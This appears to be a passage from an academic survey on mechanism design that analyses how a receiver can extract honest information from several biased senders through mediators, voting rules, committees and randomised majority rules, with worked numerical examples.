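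Suppose two sellers and a rival report to the mediator, and any two may collude. If the sellers say "good" and the rival says "bad", either the sellers lied together or the rival lied alone. No response deters both lies, so the buyer learns nothing. Adding a third seller solves the problem under the weak standard. The mediator ignores the rival and recommends buying only if all three sellers say "good". A seller and the rival could block the sale of a good product, but the seller would be worse off. Under the strong standard, this loss does not rule out the lie, because the rival may pay the seller to say "bad". The test for the strong standard then requires the mediator to give the same recommendation for good and bad products, so nothing is sold. With a fourth seller, any pair is a minority of the five senders, so the majority rule works again.

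A sender with opposing interests is more useful if lying is costly. In *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, Vaccari (2022) studied biased senders who incur a cost when they misreport. He looked for ways of organising communication that let the receiver learn everything without anyone wasting resources on lying. Only one of them is also robust to collusion and free of unnecessary complications, and it has senders with opposing biases report publicly.

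### Senders who see different signals

To extend its theorem to senders who observe only signals, the 2023 paper treats each list of signals that can occur as a state and each list that cannot occur as a mismatch. With $m$ possible lists, there are again about $m^2$ inequalities. But $m$ can be very large, since twenty senders with independent yes-or-no signals can produce more than a million lists.

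The action a sender prefers may now depend on whom he colludes with, because members of a group can share their signals. Both *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* and Abraham and colleagues assume that they do. The extension therefore applies only to games that are *k-separable*, meaning that for every list of signals, each sender prefers the same action in every group of up to $k$ senders he could join. Sellers who always want a sale meet this condition, and so do senders who all know the state.

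Arieli and colleagues give an example in which the condition fails. Five senders each see a signal that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others, and each gets a payoff of 1 if the action matches the majority of the signals. Suppose the signals are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. If sender 1 pools his information with senders 2 and 3, they know that the majority is 0, and he wants action 0. If he pools it with senders 4 and 5 instead, they know of one 0 and two 1s. The majority is then 1 unless both remaining signals are 0, which has probability 1/4, so he wants action 1.

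Collusion need not be a problem in that game. A mediator who recommends the majority of the reports gives every sender what he wants, so no group can gain by lying. But because separability fails, the method cannot list all the other rules that would keep the senders honest. Arieli and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists without separability.

Even with separability, the theorem does not fit senders who see only their own signals. Its inequalities compare the mediator's responses list by list, as if a liar knew what everybody else had seen. The five officers in the 2009 example want to avoid battle whatever the enemy's strength. Any list of their signals can occur, so one officer's lie always turns one possible list into another. The inequalities then require the mediator to recommend an attack equally often for every list, so the commander would learn nothing from the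 recommendation. Yet the scrutiny rule keeps these officers honest and helps her, because none of them knows what his colleagues have seen.

The inequalities can also be too lenient. In the game with five yes-or-no signals, suppose that senders act alone and the mediator recommends action 1 only if all five report 1. Reporting 1 instead of 0 never makes action 1 less likely, so the inequalities hold. A receiver who also wants to match the majority would obey, because she is then right with probability 17/32, compared with 16/32 without information. But if a sender has seen 0, his report matters only if the other four have all seen 1, in which case the majority is 1. He therefore lies, because reporting 1 raises his chance of a correct action from 11/16 to 12/16.

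## Many senders who vote, 2011–2025

The commander in the 2009 example bound herself to a rule before her officers reported. Shareholders, petitioners and advisory panels usually vote without such a promise from the receiver. Each voter knows a little and votes yes or no, and the receiver sees the number of yes votes and then decides as she likes. Levit and Malenko (2011), in *Nonbinding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, studied such votes in companies, where management may reject a proposal that most shareholders support. Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, applied a similar model to petitions and protests. In both models, the senders and the receiver would agree if they knew the state, and they differ only in how much evidence they need before they want to act.

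### Agreement about the facts is not enough

Suppose 100 senders vote on a proposal whose quality is equally likely to be high or low. Each sender privately sees a signal that is favourable with probability 0.8 if the quality is high and 0.2 if it is low. If the receiver adopts a high-quality proposal, each sender gets 1 and she gets $t > 1$. If she adopts a low-quality one, everybody loses 1, and if she does not adopt, everybody gets 0. The senders therefore want adoption if high quality is more likely than not, while she wants it if the odds of high quality are at least 1 to $t$.

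If all the senders vote as their signals suggest, each yes vote multiplies the odds of high quality by 4 and each no vote divides them by 4. Fifty yes votes make the odds even, and 49 make them 16 to 1 against.

Let $t=2$. The receiver adopts if she counts at least 50 yes votes. A sender's vote is pivotal (it changes her decision) only if exactly 49 of the other 99 vote yes. In that case, if his signal is favourable, the odds of high quality are even, and he may as well vote yes. If it is unfavourable, the odds are 16 to 1 against high quality, and he votes no. Honest voting is therefore an equilibrium, and the receiver almost never makes a mistake, because she expects about 80 yes votes if the quality is high and about 20 if it is low.

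Now let $t=20$. Odds of 16 to 1 against are good enough for her, so 49 yes votes persuade her, and a sender is pivotal when 48 of the others vote yes. Even if his signal is favourable, there are then only 49 favourable signals in all. He does not want a proposal that is probably bad, so he votes no. Every sender reasons this way, so nobody votes yes and she learns nothing from the count. The problem would get worse if senders with favourable signals voted no only some of the time, because a no vote would then be weaker evidence of low quality and one vote would change the odds even less.

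In general, let $\rho_H$ and $\rho_L$ be the probabilities of a favourable signal when the quality is high and low. The vote can convey information only if

$$t\;<\;\frac{\rho_H}{\rho_L}\cdot\frac{1-\rho_L}{1-\rho_H}.$$

The right-hand side is the factor by which the odds change when one unfavourable signal becomes favourable. It is 16 in the example, 2.25 for signals that are right 60 per cent of the time in either state, and 81 for signals that are right 90 per cent of the time. The condition does not depend on the number of senders. Battaglini found that when the conflict is above the threshold, the votes convey no information, however many people vote. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information*, proved that below the threshold there are equilibria in which the vote count reveals the state as the number of senders grows.

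The two sides lose all this information because of a disagreement that would rarely arise. If the receiver with $t=20$ could see all 100 signals, she and the senders would disagree only if exactly 49 were favourable, which happens about once in 30 billion votes. But an honest sender's vote would matter only in that case, so it is the only case he considers.

Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020), in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, trace the failure to the receiver's inability to commit. If she could promise to adopt the proposal only with at least 50 yes votes, the senders would vote honestly. A mediator can also get honest votes, without any promise from her. He collects the votes and recommends adoption if at least 50 are yes, but does not disclose the number. When he advises against adoption, she obeys because she cannot tell whether there were 49 yes votes or 20.

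In *Persuasion and transparency*, Gradwohl and Feddersen (2018) studied an advisory committee whose members share the same preferences. They found that if the receiver can observe what each member does, the committee cannot give her any useful information unless its preferences are close enough to hers.

### Other ways to make a non-binding vote informative

Levit and Malenko considered an activist investor who can discipline management, for instance by threatening to fight for control of the board. The threat makes the vote more informative only if the activist's interests conflict substantially with the shareholders'. In their summary of the work in *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals* (2010), they add that a binding vote always conveys some information, but a non-binding vote sometimes conveys more.

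Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini let citizens share their signals in small groups before deciding whether to protest. A group acts like one sender with better information. If three people's signals are each right 60 per cent of the time and all three are unfavourable, the odds against change are 3.4 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 for a single unfavourable signal, so the group is more willing to stay at home. But each group then counts as a single voter. In laboratory and online experiments, participants protested more informatively than the theory predicts. Strong conflict still made the protests less informative, but sharing signals reduced this effect.

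A small cost of taking part can also make turnout informative, because a person with a favourable signal will accept a higher cost to bring about a change than a person with an unfavourable one. Ekmekci and Lauermann proved that if taking part is costly and nobody enjoys it for its own sake, there are equilibria in which turnout reveals the state in a large population, however strong the conflict and however poor the signals. They conclude that forcing shareholders to vote could make a vote less informative. In a later version, *Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (2024), they found that when many people take part for other reasons, such as entertainment, turnout may convey nothing, and a small change in costs can end all informative participation.

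### A state in which only the receiver wants the proposal

All of these models assume that the two sides agree once they know the state. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (Chen 2025) drops this assumption. (Vespa and Wilson's experiment has almost the same title but concerns a different model.) A company's manager may want an acquisition that is only moderately profitable because it would give her a larger company to run, while the shareholders want only very profitable ones. Chen's example adds a state with this kind of disagreement, here called middle quality. The table shows each player's payoff if the receiver adopts the proposal; otherwise everybody gets 0.

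| | High quality | Middle quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sender | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Receiver | $t$ (more than 1) | 1 | −1 |

Let $t=2$, and let the quality be high or low with probability 0.45 each and middle with probability 0.1. A signal is favourable with probability 0.8 if the quality is high, 0.5 if it is middle and 0.2 if it is low. If 100 senders vote honestly, the receiver can expect about 80, 50 or 20 yes votes. She wants to adopt if the quality is high or middle, so she sets her cutoff between 20 and 50, at exactly 35.

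A sender is then pivotal if 34 of the other 99 vote yes. That many yes votes would be unlikely if the quality were low or middle, and far less likely if it were high. If he is pivotal, then even with a favourable signal he thinks low and middle quality about equally likely, and high quality about a billion billion times less likely than either. He loses from adoption at low or middle quality, so he votes no. Every other sender does the same, whatever their signals, so they do not vote honestly. In the version with two states, his own signal could decide his vote because being pivotal left him uncertain whether the quality was high or low, whereas here it leaves him virtually certain that he does not want the proposal.

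Chen proved that this happens in general. As the number of senders grows, the probability that a sender with a favourable signal votes yes falls towards zero in every equilibrium in which all senders use the same strategy. Senders with unfavourable signals always vote no.

Some information may still reach the receiver, because a few yes votes among many voters can be informative. In the best such equilibrium of the example with 1,000 senders, those with favourable signals vote yes about 0.6 per cent of the time, and three yes votes are enough to persuade the receiver. On average she receives 5.0 yes votes if the quality is high, 3.1 if it is middle and 1.2 if it is low. These numbers are close enough that a sender who learns his vote is pivotal cannot rule out any quality level, so his signal still matters to him. The receiver adopts 87 per cent of high-quality proposals, 60 per cent of middle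 ones and 13 per cent of low ones.

A million senders would give the receiver practically the same results, because each would vote yes less often. Chen proved that the expected number of yes votes stays below a fixed limit no matter how many senders vote, so the receiver never learns the state fully. She makes mistakes even when the quality is high or low, where everyone would agree.

The proof uses the fact that, in these equilibria, the receiver and the senders want the same decision given any count. If the count revealed the state, they would disagree whenever the quality was middle, so no such equilibrium can reveal the state. More detailed ballots do not solve the problem. Suppose the senders see signals of several strengths and can choose among several messages. In any equilibrium where more favourable signals lead to more favourable messages, all senders in a large group except those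 with the strongest signal send the lowest message. Chen conjectures that if senders used different strategies, the best outcome would have a limited number of them voting honestly while the rest ignored their signals.

### A small chance of disagreement

Even a tiny probability of the disagreement state can matter. Suppose $t=10$. Without middle quality, this is below the threshold of 16, and the count reveals the state. Now suppose middle quality has a probability of one in a million. If the 100 senders voted honestly, 44 yes votes would persuade the receiver. A sender casting the 44th would think middle quality about 40 million times as likely as high quality, so he would vote no.

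A weaker form of voting survives at $t=2$, but here none does once the group is large enough. Yes votes have to be rare, so nearly everybody votes no in every state, and a no vote is hardly evidence of anything. The odds of high over low quality given a sender's favourable signal therefore differ from the odds the receiver would infer from his no vote by a factor of only $\rho_H/\rho_L=4$, not 16. The receiver is persuaded at odds of 10 to 1 against, so just below her cutoff the odds are worse than that. The sender's favourable signal improves them to something still worse than 2.5 to 1 against, which is not enough for him.

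Chen's theorem therefore replaces the threshold of 16 with a threshold of 4 as soon as the disagreement state has any probability at all:

| Receiver's $t$ | No disagreement state | Disagreement state possible |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Count reveals the state | Count conveys something if the disagreement state is unlikely enough, otherwise nothing |
| 4 to 16 | Count reveals the state | Count conveys nothing |
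| Above 16 | Count conveys nothing | Count conveys nothing |

The entries describe the best equilibrium for a large group. When $t=2$ and high and low quality are equally likely, "unlikely enough" means below about 15 per cent. If $t$ is below 4, the receiver's mistakes become rarer as the disagreement state becomes less likely, and vanish in the limit. If $t$ is between 4 and 16, the receiver jumps from learning everything to learning nothing.

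This casts doubt on the more hopeful results for non-binding votes, because a real manager can seldom be sure that she and her shareholders would agree about every possible outcome of a deal.

### One majority rule, or two

If the receiver can commit to a voting rule and there is no disagreement state, a simple majority rule solves the problem. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025) cites Condorcet's result that the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right if its members vote honestly and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Later work extended this to strategic voters and to other cutoffs. The receiver can choose any fixed cutoff between 0 and 1 and promise to adopt the proposal if the share of yes votes exceeds it, and in a large group everyone gets their first best.

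With a disagreement state, such a rule gives only the senders their first best. Suppose the receiver promises to adopt the proposal if at least 30 per cent vote yes. Honest voting would give her what she wants, because the share of yes votes would be about 50 per cent for middle quality and 20 per cent for low. But in equilibrium, senders with favourable signals vote yes only about 47 per cent of the time. The share of yes votes is then about 37 per cent for high quality, 23 per cent for middle and 9 per cent for low, so only high-quality proposals pass. A lower cutoff would make the senders vote yes even less often.

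Chen's solution is to choose between two majority rules at random after everybody has voted. The receiver usually applies the 30 per cent rule, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ she applies a 75 per cent rule instead. With 100 senders, a vote is now pivotal in two cases:

- The 30 per cent rule applies, and 29 of the other 99 vote yes. The quality is then almost certainly low, so the sender wants to vote no whatever his signal.
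- The 75 per cent rule applies, and 74 of the others vote yes. The quality is then almost certainly high, so he wants to vote yes whatever his signal.

Either rule alone would lead him to ignore his signal, but he does not know which one will apply. If the two cases are about equally likely, his signal decides. Should the quality be low, exactly 29 of the others vote yes with probability 0.0078. Should it be high, exactly 74 do so with probability 0.041. High and low quality are equally likely beforehand, so a sender with a favourable signal votes yes if

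$$0.8\times\varepsilon\times0.041\;\ge\;0.2\times(1-\varepsilon)\times0.0078,$$

which holds when $\varepsilon$ is at least 4.5 per cent. A sender with an unfavourable signal compares the same two cases with 0.2 and 0.8 exchanged, and votes no as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 43 per cent.

The price of honesty falls quickly as the group grows:

| Senders | Vote pivotal under the 30% rule, low quality | Vote pivotal under the 75% rule, high quality | Smallest $\varepsilon$ |
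|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0078 | 0.041 | 4.5% |
| 200 | 0.00033 | 0.014 | 0.6% |
| 400 | 0.0000008 | 0.0023 | 0.009% |

Both probabilities shrink, but the one for the 30 per cent rule shrinks much faster. A low-quality proposal normally gets 20 per cent, so it has to gain 10 points for the vote to be close. A high-quality proposal normally gets 80 per cent and has to lose only 5 points. Chen proved that the receiver can always choose cutoffs like these. The probability of the higher cutoff then goes to zero as the number of senders grows, and she reaches her first best.

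For the example with $t=2$, the expected payoffs in a large group are as follows:

| | Receiver | Each sender |
|---|---|---|
| No information (she always adopts) | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Receiver sees the count and decides | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| One majority rule | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Two majority rules, chosen at random | 1.00 | 0.35 |

Even the senders prefer the random choice between two rules to a vote that leaves the receiver free to decide, although the rules serve her interests rather than theirs.

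### Why the receiver does not have to promise

The receiver would not keep to the two rules if she ran the vote herself. If half the senders voted yes, she would know that the quality is middle and would adopt the proposal even if the 75 per cent rule had been selected. As with the scrutiny rule, the senders would foresee this, so Chen assumes that the receiver can commit to the rules.

A mediator can again take over this task. He collects the votes, draws one of the two rules and tells the receiver only "adopt" or "do not adopt". With 100 senders and $\varepsilon=5$ per cent, she gets 0.99 from obeying, compared with 0.55 without information. Because she has only two actions, this is enough to make her obey. When she hears "do not adopt", she believes the quality is low with probability 98 per cent, because the 75 per cent rule is rarely the reason for that advice. In larger groups she gets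 even more from obeying.

The random rule's weakness is that honesty, which Chen proved to be an equilibrium, is not the only one. If senders with favourable signals vote yes only about 47 per cent of the time, as they would under the 30 per cent rule alone, the share of yes votes almost never comes near 75 per cent. The higher cutoff then has no effect on how anyone votes, and no sender gains by changing his vote. Only high-quality proposals pass. In a large group each sender gets close to 0.45, compared with 0.35 from honesty, so the senders have good reason to prefer this equilibrium. They can reach it without meeting or exchanging signals, as long as each expects the others to vote this way.

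### Votes and conversations

These failures are consistent with the theorem that three or more senders with private channels can achieve without a mediator whatever they could achieve with one, because the theorem is about long private conversations. A vote lasts a single round and the receiver sees the whole count, so the senders cannot turn their votes into a recommendation before she learns more than the recommendation.

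Even one round of open discussion among the senders would help. According to *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, Coughlan showed in 2000 that talking before a vote leads voters with similar preferences to a good decision. Here the senders have the same preferences, so they could share their signals honestly, work out the quality and send the receiver a joint recommendation. She would follow it, since she could expect 0.90 instead of 0.55. But they would recommend only high-quality proposals, as under a single majority rule.

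The receiver gets her first best only if the senders don't learn how the others voted or which rule applies. If they knew, those who could see that the quality was middle would change their reports. The protocols for long conversations can keep this information secret, so in principle the random rule needs no mediator. Like the scrutiny rule, it works in large groups only if each new sender adds information, rather than a fixed amount being divided among more senders.

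## Signals that cannot be checked against one another, 2002–2026

The officers and voters in the earlier examples all saw signs of the same fact, so a report that differed from the rest was suspicious. Other senders know different facts. The April 2026 version of *Divide and Confer*, by Best and colleagues, gives the example of a chief executive considering a new product. The marketing manager knows the demand for it and the production manager knows the cost. If demand and cost are independent, neither report can be used to check the other. A mediator can still exploit the fact that neither manager knows what the other will say.

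### Four experts and one project

In *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts* (1999; journal version 2002), Wolinsky studied experts whose preferences match one another's but differ from the receiver's. Each expert has an independent piece of information, and everyone's payoff depends on how many pieces are favourable.

Suppose four experts each examine a different part of a project, and each part is equally likely to be good or bad. If the receiver approves a project with $S$ good parts, she gets $S-1.5$ and each expert gets $S-2.5$. If she rejects it, everybody gets 0. She therefore prefers to approve when at least two parts are good, while the experts prefer approval only when at least three are. With no information, she approves and expects a payoff of 0.5.

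If the experts report directly to the receiver and she believes them, she approves the project when at least two say "good". The report of an expert who has found a good part then changes her decision only if the project has exactly two good parts. That is not enough for him, so he says "bad". As in the votes with strong conflict, every expert gives the same report and she learns nothing. Wolinsky found that this happens whenever the experts' preferences differ enough from the receiver's and she can neither commit to a rule nor let them talk to one another.

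The receiver does better if the experts confer before they report, and better still if they confer only in small groups. If all four confer, they recommend projects with at least three good parts. She follows this advice because the projects they reject have 1.45 good parts on average.

Now suppose they confer in two pairs, and each pair says "approve" only if both its parts are good. She approves if at least one pair says so. A pair's report affects her decision only when the other pair has not said "approve", in which case the other pair has an average of 2/3 of a good part. A pair with two good parts then expects 2.67 good parts in total and wants approval, while a pair with one expects 1.67 and does not. She now approves every project with three or four good parts, and a third of those with two.

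A mediator can do better than this with a less intuitive rule. Each expert reports to him privately, and he recommends approval if no parts are good or if at least two are, but not if exactly one is.

An expert who has found a good part gains nothing on average by hiding it. If exactly one of the other parts is good, which has probability 3/8, hiding his part stops a project that is worth −0.5 to him. If none of the others is good, which has probability 1/8, hiding it leads the mediator to recommend a project that is worth −1.5 to him. The expected gain and the expected loss are both 3/16. An expert with a bad part loses by calling it good, because the lie most often gets a project with only one good part recommended.

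| How the experts report | Projects she approves | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Separately and directly | All | 0.500 |
| After all four confer | At least three good parts | 0.531 |
| After conferring in pairs | A pair has two good parts | 0.594 |
| Privately to a mediator | Any number of good parts except one | 0.625 |
| She sees the parts herself | At least two good parts | 0.719 |

No rule that keeps the experts honest gives her more than 0.625. (A rule that approves half the projects with two good parts does equally well here, but the stranger rule would be strictly better if every project were worth slightly more to her.) She gets what she wants in every state except the one with no good parts. Wolinsky proved that a receiver who can commit to a rule reaches this result in some cases, and Best and colleagues report that the optimal rule in that model can have several acceptance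 ranges.

Wolinsky's experts can also prove one of the two signals. *Verifiability and effective persuasion* (Cabau and Li, 2022) showed that the outcome depends heavily on which one. If the experts above could prove only that a part is good, nothing would change, because they want to hide good parts. If they could prove only that a part is bad, the receiver could treat silence as "good" and approve when at least two experts were silent. An expert with a bad part would show it, because whenever he is pivotal he wants her to reject, and an expert with a good part would have nothing to show. She would then get her first best in direct talk. Cabau and Li give the example of accountants, who can show the board an error they have found but cannot prove that they found none.

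The experts may prefer an equilibrium in which one of them never reveals anything. If the other three report one good part between them, the receiver expects a total of 1.5 and is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, so she may reject. An equilibrium in which she does so raises each expert's expected payoff from 0.03 to 0.125 and lowers hers from 0.719 to 0.625.

### Why she need not bind herself

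If the receiver ran the strange rule herself, she would have to approve a project after hearing that all four parts were bad, and she would not want to. With a mediator, she hears only "approve" and cannot tell whether the project has no good parts or several, so she does best to follow the advice.

Best and colleagues state the general result as a lemma. When the receiver has two actions, she obeys the honest rule that is best for her, so she would gain nothing by committing to it in advance. Results about mediators therefore also apply to committees and elections with a fixed voting rule. With more than two actions the lemma can fail, and Best and colleagues cite a counterexample by Whitmeyer.

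### Two senders with three signals

In Best and colleagues' example, the senders favor acceptance more than the receiver does, whereas Wolinsky's experts favor it less. Each of two senders independently sees a signal of −1, 0 or 1, all equally likely, and the state is the sum of the two signals. If the receiver accepts, she gets a payoff equal to the state and each sender gets the state plus 3. If she rejects, everyone gets 0.

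The senders always want the receiver to accept, because acceptance is worth at least 1 to them. A single sender who knew both signals would therefore always ask for acceptance, so the receiver would learn nothing and her expected payoff would be 0. If she knew both signals herself, her expected payoff would be 4/9.

Suppose the mediator looks only at the reported total. He recommends rejection if it is −2 or −1, and acceptance if it is 0. If it is 1 or 2 he recommends acceptance only a third of the time. A total of 1 comes from two of the nine pairs of signals and a total of 2 from one, so the receiver expects

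$$\tfrac13\cdot\frac{2\times1+1\times2}{9}=\frac{4}{27}\approx0.148.$$

The rule looks wasteful, since everybody wants acceptance when the total is high. But the rejections at the top are what stop the senders from exaggerating. Take a sender who has seen −1 and considers reporting 0:

- If the other has −1, the mediator rejects either way.
- If the other has 0, the lie turns a rejection into an acceptance worth 2 to him.
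- If the other has 1, the true total is 0 and honesty would have brought acceptance, worth 3. The lie cuts the probability to 1/3, which costs him 2.

The three cases are equally likely, so the gain and the loss cancel. The calculation is the same for a sender who has seen 0 and considers reporting 1. Every other lie leaves the liar strictly worse off. For instance, a sender who reports 1 after seeing −1 gains 1 in one case and 2/3 in another, but loses 2 in the third. Best and colleagues proved that no rule based on the total alone gives the receiver more.

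The mediator can improve on it by looking at the separate reports. The table shows the probability of acceptance under the best rule overall.

| | Other reports −1 | Other reports 0 | Other reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender reports −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sender reports 0 | 0 | 3/7 | 5/7 |
| Sender reports 1 | 1 | 5/7 | 0 |

The receiver gains only when the total is 1, because the mediator never recommends acceptance when the total is 2, and a total of 0 is worth nothing to her. Her expected payoff is 2/9 × 5/7 = 10/63, or about 0.159.

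A sender's expected payoffs from each possible report, when the other sender is honest, are as follows:

| He has seen | Reports −1 | Reports 0 | Reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | **1.000** | 1.000 | 0.810 |
| 0 | 1.333 | **1.381** | 1.381 |
| 1 | 1.667 | 1.762 | **1.952** |

For example, the entry for a sender who has seen −1 and reports 0 is the average of 0, 3/7 × 2 and 5/7 × 3, which is 1. In every row, the honest report does at least as well as the others.

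The improvement comes from treating two kinds of zero total differently. The mediator always recommends acceptance after reports of −1 and 1, but only 3/7 of the time after two reports of 0. The receiver is no worse off, since a zero total is worth 0 to her either way. The change hurts a sender who has seen −1 but reports 0, because he is no longer sure of acceptance when the other sender has 0. That makes the lie less attractive, so the mediator can recommend acceptance more often when the total is 1.

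To see that no rule does better, write $p_{-+}$ for the probability of acceptance after reports of −1 and 1, and so on. A sender with −1 must not gain by reporting 0, and a sender with 0 must not gain by reporting 1:

$$p_{--}+p_{-0}+3p_{-+}\ \ge\ 2p_{00}+3p_{0+},\qquad 2p_{-0}+3p_{00}+p_{0+}\ \ge\ 2p_{-+}+4p_{++}.$$

Adding three times the left inequality to twice the right one removes $p_{00}$ and leaves

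$$7p_{0+}+8p_{++}\ \le\ 3p_{--}+7p_{-0}+5p_{-+}.$$

The receiver's payoff is $\tfrac29(p_{0+}+p_{++}-p_{-0}-p_{--})$. By the last inequality, seven times the expression in parentheses is at most $5p_{-+}-4p_{--}-p_{++}$, which is at most 5. Her payoff is therefore at most 2/9 × 5/7 = 10/63, which the rule achieves.

### Many senders who divide the same information

With more senders and more possible signals, the best rule can become very complicated, but Best and colleagues found that it becomes simple again when the group is large. They let $N$ senders see independent signals with mean 0, and define the state as the sum of the signals divided by $\sqrt N$. The variance of the state then does not depend on $N$, so a larger group divides the same information into smaller pieces. By the central limit theorem, the state is approximately normal in a large group. Let its variance be 1, and let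 acceptance in state $x$ be worth $x+r$ to the receiver and $x+b$ to each sender, with $b>r$. The two sides disagree when $x$ is between $-b$ and $-r$.

A sender in a large group knows almost nothing about the total and can hardly change it. If the large-group limit were taken literally, his report would never matter, and any rule would seem to keep him honest. Best and colleagues avoid this problem by examining how fast his payoff changes when he moves the reported total by a tiny amount $\delta$.

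Suppose the mediator recommends acceptance only when the reported total lies between a low cutoff $\ell$ and a high cutoff $h$. A sender who adds $\delta$ to the total changes the recommendation in two cases:

- The true total is just below $\ell$. The lie brings acceptance, worth $\ell+b$ to him. This has probability $\varphi(\ell)\,\delta$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density.
- The true total is just below $h$. The lie brings rejection and costs him $h+b$. This has probability $\varphi(h)\,\delta$.

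Subtracting $\delta$ from the total has the opposite effects. If one side were larger, either exaggerating or understating would pay, so the rule keeps senders honest only if

$$\varphi(\ell)\,(\ell+b)=\varphi(h)\,(h+b).$$

Senders with higher signals value acceptance very slightly more, so a higher report must also make acceptance more likely. It does if $\varphi(\ell)$ is at least $\varphi(h)$, meaning that the distribution is at least as dense at the low cutoff as at the high one.

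The same reasoning shows why one middle range is best. Consider any rule based on the total, and let it accept at a reported total of $x$. This adds $\varphi(x)(x+r)$ to the receiver's payoff. It also changes what a sender gains by exaggerating, because with a lie of $\delta$ the rule accepts at $x$ when the true total is only $x-\delta$. The change, per unit of $\delta$, is $\varphi(x)\big(x(x+b)-1\big)$. The mediator weighs these two effects, with some weight $\alpha>0$ on the temptation to lie, and accepts where

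$$x+r\ \ge\ \alpha\big(x(x+b)-1\big).$$

The left side is a straight line and the right side is an upward-opening parabola, so the line lies above the parabola only between two points, which are the cutoffs.

### A case with numbers

Let $b=1$ and $r=0$. The receiver wants acceptance when the total is above 0, and the senders want it when the total is above −1. With $r=0$ the last condition becomes a quadratic equation whose two solutions multiply to −1, so $h=-1/\ell$. Putting this into the honesty condition gives $\ell\approx-0.51$ and $h\approx1.96$. A total near −0.51 is about six times as likely as one near 1.96, and a sender who is caught when the total is near 1.96 loses 2.96, about six times the 0.49 he gains when it is near −0.51.

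| Rule | Totals accepted | Probability of acceptance | Receiver | Each sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information, always accept | All | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| What the senders want | Above −1 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| Best honest rule | −0.51 to 1.96 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| First best | Above 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

If a single sender knew the total, the receiver would always end up following his wishes. Dividing his knowledge among many senders raises her payoff from 0.24 to 0.29. Compared with the rule the senders prefer, she gains 0.108 by rejecting totals between −1 and −0.51 and loses 0.058 by rejecting totals above 1.96. Totals above 1.96 occur in about 2.5 per cent of cases, and rejecting them hurts everyone, including the senders, because all would prefer to accept.

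The receiver loses little by rejecting very high totals, because honest senders rarely produce them. Exaggeration makes these totals proportionally much more likely, and the effect grows with the total. For the same reason, the receiver can always improve slightly on the senders' preferred rule in a large group, however small the bias. If she rejects a few totals just above −1, she avoids a loss of nearly 1 each time, and the senders are almost indifferent. She can then restore honesty by also rejecting totals so far out in the upper tail that she loses almost nothing.

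The gain is small when the two sides nearly agree and large when they do not:

| Bias $b$ (with $r=0$) | Totals accepted | Receiver, best honest rule | Receiver, senders' preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.39 to 2.60 | 0.357 | 0.352 |
| 1 | −0.51 to 1.96 | 0.292 | 0.242 |
| 2 | −0.65 to 1.53 | 0.200 | 0.054 |
| 5 | −0.82 to 1.21 | 0.093 | 0.000 |

A more demanding receiver can learn nothing from the rule. With $b=1$, this happens when the receiver wants acceptance only if the total exceeds about 0.62, because the two cutoffs meet and the mediator always recommends rejection. In general, it happens when $r$ is below $\tfrac12\big(b-\sqrt{b^2+4}\big)$. The senders' preferred rule stops being useful at a lower threshold, 0.29 for the same bias.

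Best and colleagues proved that the middle-range rule is the only optimal rule in the limit, so the optimal rules for large finite groups come ever closer to it. Looking at the separate reports, rather than only their total, no longer helps the mediator. In the example with two senders, a sender who had seen 0 knew that a zero total meant two zeros, and the mediator could use that knowledge against a liar. In a group of thousands, a sender's own signal tells him almost nothing about how the others' signals make up a given total.

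The form of the rule changes if the senders' biases differ and the mediator knows them. Best and colleagues worked out an example with two equally large groups whose biases are 0.1 and 0.3. The mediator considers each group's average report separately and is more willing to accept a given total if the favourable reports come from the less biased group. He still rejects when both groups' reports are extremely favourable.

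### Divided and added information

With a middle-range rule, the receiver stays well short of her first best however many senders there are. Suppose the mediator instead recommended acceptance whenever the reported total was above 0. In a group of 10,000, where each sender can move the total by about 0.01, exaggerating would gain a sender only about 0.004 on average. With no loss to offset that gain, everyone would exaggerate, and the reported total, which usually lies between −2 and 2, would rise by 100.

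Gerardi and colleagues' scrutiny rule avoided this problem because each new officer added information, so a large group could do without any one of them. When senders divide a fixed amount of information, the others never know enough to replace any one sender's share.

The difference remains when the signals are independent. Suppose the state is their sum, so that each new sender adds information. The sum of 100 signals with variance 1 has a standard deviation of 10, and it lies in the disagreement range between −1 and 0 only 4 per cent of the time. With 10,000 senders, it lies there 0.4 per cent of the time. The mediator can therefore give the senders exactly what they want, and the receiver still gets nearly everything she wants. If the senders instead divide a fixed amount of information, the total lies in that range 34 per cent of the time, however many senders there are.

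Whether a larger group brings more information depends on the question. A government that wants to know a policy's total effect can ask officials in a hundred districts or in a thousand smaller ones. Either way, it is asking about the same total, and the thousand officials disagree with it as often as the hundred. Best and colleagues argue that most earlier work on large groups, including work on voting, assumed that new members add information, and that its hopeful conclusions depend on that assumption.

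### Committees of a fixed size

Middle-range rules also appear when signals are correlated and the committee's size is fixed. Kattwinkel and Winter proved that when committee members share a bias, a rule with a single acceptance range is always among the best for the designer. When the conflict of interest is large, the best rule either ignores the reports or rejects when they are at either extreme. In a jury, the second kind of rule acquits even when the reports point most strongly to guilt, as the paper's subtitle, *Acquitting the Guilty*, suggests.

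Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and three jurors each see a sign that points the right way two times out of three. The judge gets 1 if she convicts a guilty defendant and −1 if she convicts an innocent one. Each juror gets 1 and −0.1 in the same two cases, so the jurors want a conviction even if all three have seen signs of innocence. The judge's best rule that keeps the jurors honest is to acquit if at most one reports guilt, convict if two do, and convict only 16 per cent of the time if all three do. She therefore acquits 84 per cent of the time when the evidence of guilt is strongest. Her expected payoff is 0.13, compared with 0 without information and 0.24 if she could see all three signs herself.

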